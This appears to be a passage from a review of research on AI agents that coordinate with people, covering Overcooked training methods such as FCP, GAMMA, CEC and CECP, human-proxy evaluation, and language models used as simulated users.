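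With people, the lead was 26.5 points, about three times its standard error. Thirty-two people each played all 12 maps with both agents, for up to 50 seconds per map. They spent less time waiting for help from BASS, pushed large objects in more consistent directions with it, and rated it more helpful. The test between agents ranked the two methods correctly but greatly underestimated the difference. This may be because a person can take advantage of a competent partner, whereas two weak agents get stuck when either makes a mistake.

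A separate set of tests between agents, with different baseline scores, shows how much the human model contributed. On the first challenge, the diffusion policy scored 38.3% and BASS 50.3%. BASS lost nearly all of this advantage when it planned with random partner actions instead of predicted ones, scoring 39.7%. Replacing its learned physics with the game's own simulator raised its score from 50.3% to 54.2%. With unfamiliar objects, BASS scored 43.5%, compared with 36.5% using random partner actions and 53.3% using the game's simulator. Predicting the partner was therefore important in both challenges, while errors in the learned physics lowered the score more when the objects were new.

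BASS still often failed to cooperate. The researchers reviewed the games for three common problems. BASS failed to let go during a handover in 34% of cases, compared with 80% for the diffusion policy, and failed to grasp large objects in 48%, compared with 91%. It improved least at coming when its partner needed help, failing in 56% of cases compared with 69%. Choosing the action that makes the most immediate progress may not be enough if the agent must first walk away from a nearby object to help.

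Learning by trial and error was also harder than in Overcooked. Agents that earned rewards only for completing parts of the task rarely completed any, so the researchers had to reward them for each movement in the right direction. This encouraged the agents to move in similar ways even when they chose different routes. On one map, an agent trained to cope with varied conventions scored 63% with familiar partners and 38% with unfamiliar ones, while BASS scored 79% and 71%.

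### Who crosses first?

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler task with continuous movement. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Positions and speeds are continuous, but the actions are discrete because each player can only accelerate, slow down or hold speed. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. Their interests also conflict, since the first to cross gains 50 points. A collision leaves the car with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

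The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared those with high and low combined scores. They found three patterns in the successful games:

- **A predictable outcome.** It became clear early on who would go first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of a network's predictions. If car first, pedestrian first and collision are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and it falls to 0.57 bits if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
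- **Complementary aims.** One player pushed ahead while the other gave way. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for purely selfish to 90° for purely altruistic. In successful games, the two angles added up to about 90°.
- **Respect for an advantage.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first.

Yang and colleagues wrote these patterns into a language model's instructions as social norms. Language models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained a small network to copy the model's decisions. Twenty-four new people then played with this network and with three others based on different instructions. With the social norms, the players' average combined score was nearly four times as high as with a plain description of the task, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. It was only 12% higher than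 with instructions that put avoiding collisions first.

The researchers also trained agents to imitate people directly. An agent that learned only from the most successful games did worse than agents that learned from a wider range. They attribute this to a lack of examples of recovery from mistakes, which fits the theory of compounding error. But the most successful games were also a smaller data set, so having less data could also explain the result.

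In games between agents, none of the imitators matched the agent with social norms. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination is too strong, because they tried only one kind of small network and never tested the imitators with people. The participants believed they might be playing with another person, so the results don't show how people would treat a car they knew was driving itself.

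## Can simulated partners replace human data?

An agent can also train with simulated partners that were not trained on human data. They require only computing time, and a designer can make as many as needed. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether an agent trained this way works with people as well as one trained with a human model. Most of their experiments use Overcooked, often in the same few kitchens, which makes the results easier to compare.

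### A cloned human model against self-play

Carroll and colleagues compared their agent, which was trained with a cloned human model, to two agents that used no human data. One learned through self-play and the other through population-based training, in which a group of agents play with each other and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst.

The first tests paired the agents with a human proxy, the clone trained on the other half of the recordings. The two agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match the score of a clone playing in their place. The agent trained with the other clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the proxy itself, to measure how much a perfect human model would help. That agent generally did better still, so errors in the human model lowered scores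 even in simulation.

Sixty people then took the proxy's place, each playing with one agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the clone outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was smaller than with the proxy, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when its partner was in the way. People learned to stand somewhere else, which the proxy couldn't do.

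The clone couldn't learn either, so the agent trained with it never learned that a partner might adapt. The clone was also a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which may be why training with it helped less there. The clone's errors did more harm to a planning program, because it assumed that its partner would act exactly like the clone. When it was paired with the proxy instead, it got stuck in loops.

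The clone might have helped not only because it resembles people but also because it acts more randomly than a fully trained agent, so an agent that trains with it meets a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because the population-trained agent had met several partners and did no better. But they suggested that training in many different kitchens might make self-play work. Later researchers tried more varied partners first, and then more varied kitchens.

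### Partners at three levels of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached about half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to earn the highest average reward with all of them.

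In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams delivered significantly more soups with the FCP agent than with agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a cloned human model. People also preferred the FCP agent to the one trained with the cloned model, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = .047).

The less skilled partners made a large difference. These are the average deliveries in simulated games of 540 steps:

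| Test partner | Agent trained with all three versions | Agent trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of partners mattered less. With the proxy, the average rose from 8.4 deliveries with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. The weaker partners may have helped partly because people spent much of each game standing still, which fully trained agents rarely do. The FCP agent also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

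The comparison put human data at a disadvantage, though. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games in each kitchen and trained the human model on half of that play, about a third as much per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues' clone had. The study shows that varied simulated partners can beat a clone trained on very few games, but a better human model might have narrowed the gap.

A common objection is that simulated partners don't make human mistakes. An untrained network moves at random, whereas a human beginner may understand the recipe but put a plate down in an awkward place. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room, the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online could end up standing in a corner or repeatedly picking up and putting down the same onion. One of these agents had been trained with the human model, so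 using human data hadn't solved the problem.

### Generating new partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to fill the gaps between the partners in a population. Their method, GAMMA, uses a generative model, a neural network that can produce new partners resembling the ones it learned from. An encoder summarises a player's behaviour in a recorded game $\tau$ as 16 numbers, $z$. A decoder then predicts each of the player's actions $a_t$ from $z$ and from what the player had seen and done up to that point, $\tau_{<t}$. With $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$, training aims to maximise the average of

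$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, as behaviour cloning does. The second keeps the summaries close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it does so. The decoder is then likely to produce sensible play from a random draw from that distribution. Each draw produces a new partner, which keeps the same $z$ for a whole game. A draw between the summaries of two known players may produce a partner with some habits of each.

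The recorded games can come from people, simulated partners or both. When they had few human games, Liang and colleagues first trained the model on 100,000 simulated games and then adjusted it using the human ones. They also drew $z$ from near the average summary of the human games, so that the agent trained more with human-like partners.

Eighty people then tested nine agents in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, adds tomatoes, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. Besides FCP, the researchers used two other simulated populations. MEP rewards partners for acting in varied ways, while CoMeDi trains partners that score badly with each other, so that they learn different conventions. The average scores with people were:

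| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Counter Circuit with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter | Multi-strategy Counter with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Simulated partners are not always better than human data. In Multi-strategy Counter, an ordinary cloned human model was a better training partner than any of the three simulated populations without GAMMA. But in Counter Circuit, two of the populations beat the clone, and the best population scored 50 points more than the worst. The choice of simulated partners can therefore matter more than whether the agent uses human data. FCP's low scores call for some caution, because Liang and colleagues built its population from eight self-play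 agents instead of 32.

CoMeDi did badly in Multi-strategy Counter because its partners never learned to use tomatoes. A partner who makes onion soup and one who makes tomato soup can ruin each other's work beyond repair, and CoMeDi's training avoids such pairs. GAMMA could not generate the missing strategy from CoMeDi's games, so its agent never used tomatoes either.

Combining simulated and human games produced the highest average in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report improvements of 60% and 43% over the strongest earlier methods, but the improvements calculated from their averages are 20% and 9%. In Multi-strategy Counter, the combined approach did not differ significantly from the agent trained with an ordinary clone (p = .43).

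Comparing the two GAMMA agents that used MEP gives a rough idea of what the human games added. The agent that also used human games scored 10 points more in Counter Circuit and 5 more in Multi-strategy Counter. If we treat the average scores as independent, these leads are about 2.8 and 1.2 times their standard errors. The human games probably helped in Counter Circuit, but the lead in Multi-strategy Counter could easily be due to chance.

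### Changing the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested Carroll and colleagues' other suggestion. Their method, CEC, trains a single agent through self-play in a constantly changing kitchen. A program rearranges the counters, pots and ingredients, and can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ different kitchens. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of training to use as tests.

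In a fixed kitchen, two copies of an agent can learn a routine, such as walking to the third tile and pressing "interact", that fails when the partner does something different. When the kitchen keeps changing, the agent has to learn how to make soup and how to respond to its partner's position. Jha and colleagues suggest that it also learns general habits, such as avoiding collisions, that work with unfamiliar partners.

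In one game that illustrates this, two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different target squares. An FCP agent coordinated fairly well with new partners in the grid it had trained on, but failed when the targets moved. The CEC agent had never seen that grid, yet it earned a normalised reward of 0.931 there with new partners, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. In Overcooked, FCP scored zero in all 100 new test kitchens. So did E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner partly random and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions.

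Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored significantly higher with CEC than with FCP, although FCP, unlike CEC, had trained in these kitchens. They scored higher with E3T than with CEC, but found CEC more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with it less. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gave way to people even when people's plans were inefficient, which pleased them but lowered the team's score.

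These results support the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, because self-play agents worked much better with people after experiencing more situations. But the study didn't include an agent trained with a human model, so it can't show whether training in varied kitchens fully replaces using such a model.

Zhang and colleagues later combined varied partners with varied kitchens in a method called CECP. They first trained six agents through self-play across many kitchens and saved each at three stages, giving 18 partners. They then trained the final agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. CECP also trains the agent to predict the kitchen's next state. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well. Without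 this prediction task, the agents did clearly worse with partners from other training runs.

Seventy-three people each played in one of the same two kitchens, completing one 200-step game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner). People also rated CECP more adaptable and less frustrating. The other four agents had trained in these kitchens, but CECP and CEC had not.

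CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, but less accurately for people who scored poorly. It may therefore be least accurate for beginners, although they might benefit most from a partner that can anticipate their movements.

This is strong evidence that simulated training has improved, but it doesn't show that human recordings no longer help, because none of the five competing methods was trained on human data. The study also left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC when paired with people, and the version of GAMMA trained on both human and simulated games.

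### What a partner population leaves out

Adding partners to a population can make it more likely to include an uncommon convention. If 1% of self-play runs settle on a particular convention, the chance that at least one of 32 runs does so is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. With 128 runs, it rises to 72%. But extra runs don't help with behaviour that self-play never produces, such as waiting to see what the other cook will do.

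Varied partners also help only if the agent has to respond to them differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the action probabilities of partners in each population differed in the same situations, with zero meaning that all the partners act alike. The average was 0.30 for CECP's partners, 0.31 for FCP's, 0.34 for MEP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. CECP's agent did best with people even though its partners varied least by this measure, probably because the changing kitchens gave it other kinds of experience.

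A population can include both beginners and experts without including any partner whose skill changes during a game. In FCP and CECP, each partner stays at the same stage of training for a whole game, and each GAMMA partner keeps the same $z$. Once the agent has recognised a beginner, it can treat that partner as a beginner until the game ends, which would be a mistake with a person who is improving quickly. The agent also hasn't trained with an expert who tires and starts to miss soups.

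Nested training, which Biswas and colleagues used for NestRL, supplies simulated partners that adapt to the agent during play but don't get tired. A designer could also simulate learning by replacing an early version of a partner with a later one partway through a game, or simulate tiring by making the partner pause more often as the game goes on. But the designer would need recordings of people over time to choose realistic rates of learning and tiring.

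### What the tests can measure

Many of these experiments first test agents with a human proxy, often trained on very little data. Zhang and colleagues' proxies learned from only five games per kitchen, or three in Forced Coordination. An agent trained with a clone has an advantage in these tests, because the clone and the proxy learn from the same data set in the same way. In Liang and colleagues' proxy tests, the agent trained with a clone did about as well as the one that combined human and simulated games. When the partners were people, the agent trained with a clone scored 53.5 in Counter Circuit, compared with 91.1 for the other agent.

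Most cloned proxies also don't learn or tire. The Hanabi proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues can use earlier events in a game, but they don't improve with practice. Carroll and colleagues' clones needed a rule that made them move at random after being stuck in one place for three steps. An agent that keeps to its own route can therefore wait for such a partner to move, while a person might refuse to give way.

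Proxies are still useful for choosing which agents to test with people. FCP ranked first in tests with proxies and in tests with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* likewise found that training agents with varied, imperfect partners helped them coordinate with both proxies and 40 people.

However, a high score with a proxy doesn't show that a simulated partner behaves like a person. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) trained simulated people with an added model of inner speech and tested them as stand-ins for real ones. With a human proxy in Cramped Room, they averaged 151.8 points, compared with 115.8 for ordinary behaviour cloning. They may have scored higher because they were more human-like or because they were better players.

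Tests with real people avoid these problems, but they are very short:

| Study | People | Play with each agent | Agents that used human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Five games of 400 steps | 1 of 3 |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | About four one-minute games | 1 of 5 |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | One 60-second game | 3 of 9 |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | One 200-step game | None |
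| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | One 200-step game | None |

*CooT* (2025) gave its 36 participants longer, but their eight 200-step games with each agent still took only 5.3 minutes, or about 40 seconds per game. People change even within such short sessions. In Liang and colleagues' study, about half the participants were new to Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games. Randomising the order of the agents prevented this from favouring any one of them. But the studies can't show which agent people would do best with after an hour, when they had become more skilled or tired.

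### Checking how agents handle the unexpected

Average scores can also hide rare failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried to measure their agents' reliability by having people play with them. The results varied so much that they would have needed a very large number of participants, so they instead used unit testing, a software engineering method for checking how a program handles specific unusual cases.

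Each test puts an Overcooked agent in a situation where the right response is clear. In some tests, the kitchen is in an unusual state, such as with a finished soup left on a counter. In others, the partner behaves awkwardly, for instance by insisting on walking through where the agent is standing. The rest require memory. For example, the agent has to notice when its partner has stopped playing and take over the partner's jobs.

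None of the trained agents scored above 65%. Knott and colleagues also tested a hand-written program that chooses a task and plans how to complete it. It scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchens, 95% on those with awkward partners and 75% on those that required memory, so the situations were manageable even for a program much simpler than a person.

The agents did better on the tests when their training games started from situations that had occurred in play between people, but their average score with simulated people stayed the same or fell. Recordings of human play can therefore be useful even without an accurate human model, and a designer who looked only at average scores would have missed the benefit.

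Training with 20 clones instead of one improved the test results and the average score. All the clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights, because there wasn't enough play from each person to train a separate clone. Hand-written human models varied much more, but training with populations of them generally didn't help and sometimes made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that so much variety made the task too hard to learn. Their best results came from training with ten clones and ten hand-written models.

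The later studies of FCP, GAMMA, CEC and CECP relied mainly on average scores and people's ratings, so it is unclear how many of these tests their agents would pass.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Large language models (LLMs) have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they might imitate people without new recordings. The largest comparisons between simulated and real people come from customer service, where developers often test AI agents with an LLM playing the customer. Talking to a shop's agent is quite different from sharing a kitchen, but tests in both settings depend on the simulated person responding realistically.

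In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. They scored similarity to people out of 100 by combining six measures, including how customers wrote, reacted to mistakes and rated the service. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best model scored 76.0.

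The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course without complaining when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. Four models trained to imitate users or other people scored between 47 and 67, below the best general models. More capable models resembled people more closely within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. The leading models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

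The result can also depend on which model plays the human. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same shopping agent with different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then had people do 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. By design, the agent's average success rate with simulated customers across these levels was 50%. With people in the United States the average was close, at 45.2%, but the difference at each level averaged about 15 percentage points. The agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, but 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs. Some improvement on the tasks it had always failed was likely anyway, because they were chosen for those failures, some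 of which may have been bad luck.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with these simulated customers would therefore be less informative about how well the agent served the second group.

A simulated teammate also has to change its behaviour as it gets to know its partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared openly available language models with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when their partners kept changing. Most of the models either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. Giving the models the history of the game or describing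 the game differently didn't make them behave consistently like people. An agent trained with such a model could therefore learn the wrong idea of how people respond to a teammate they know.
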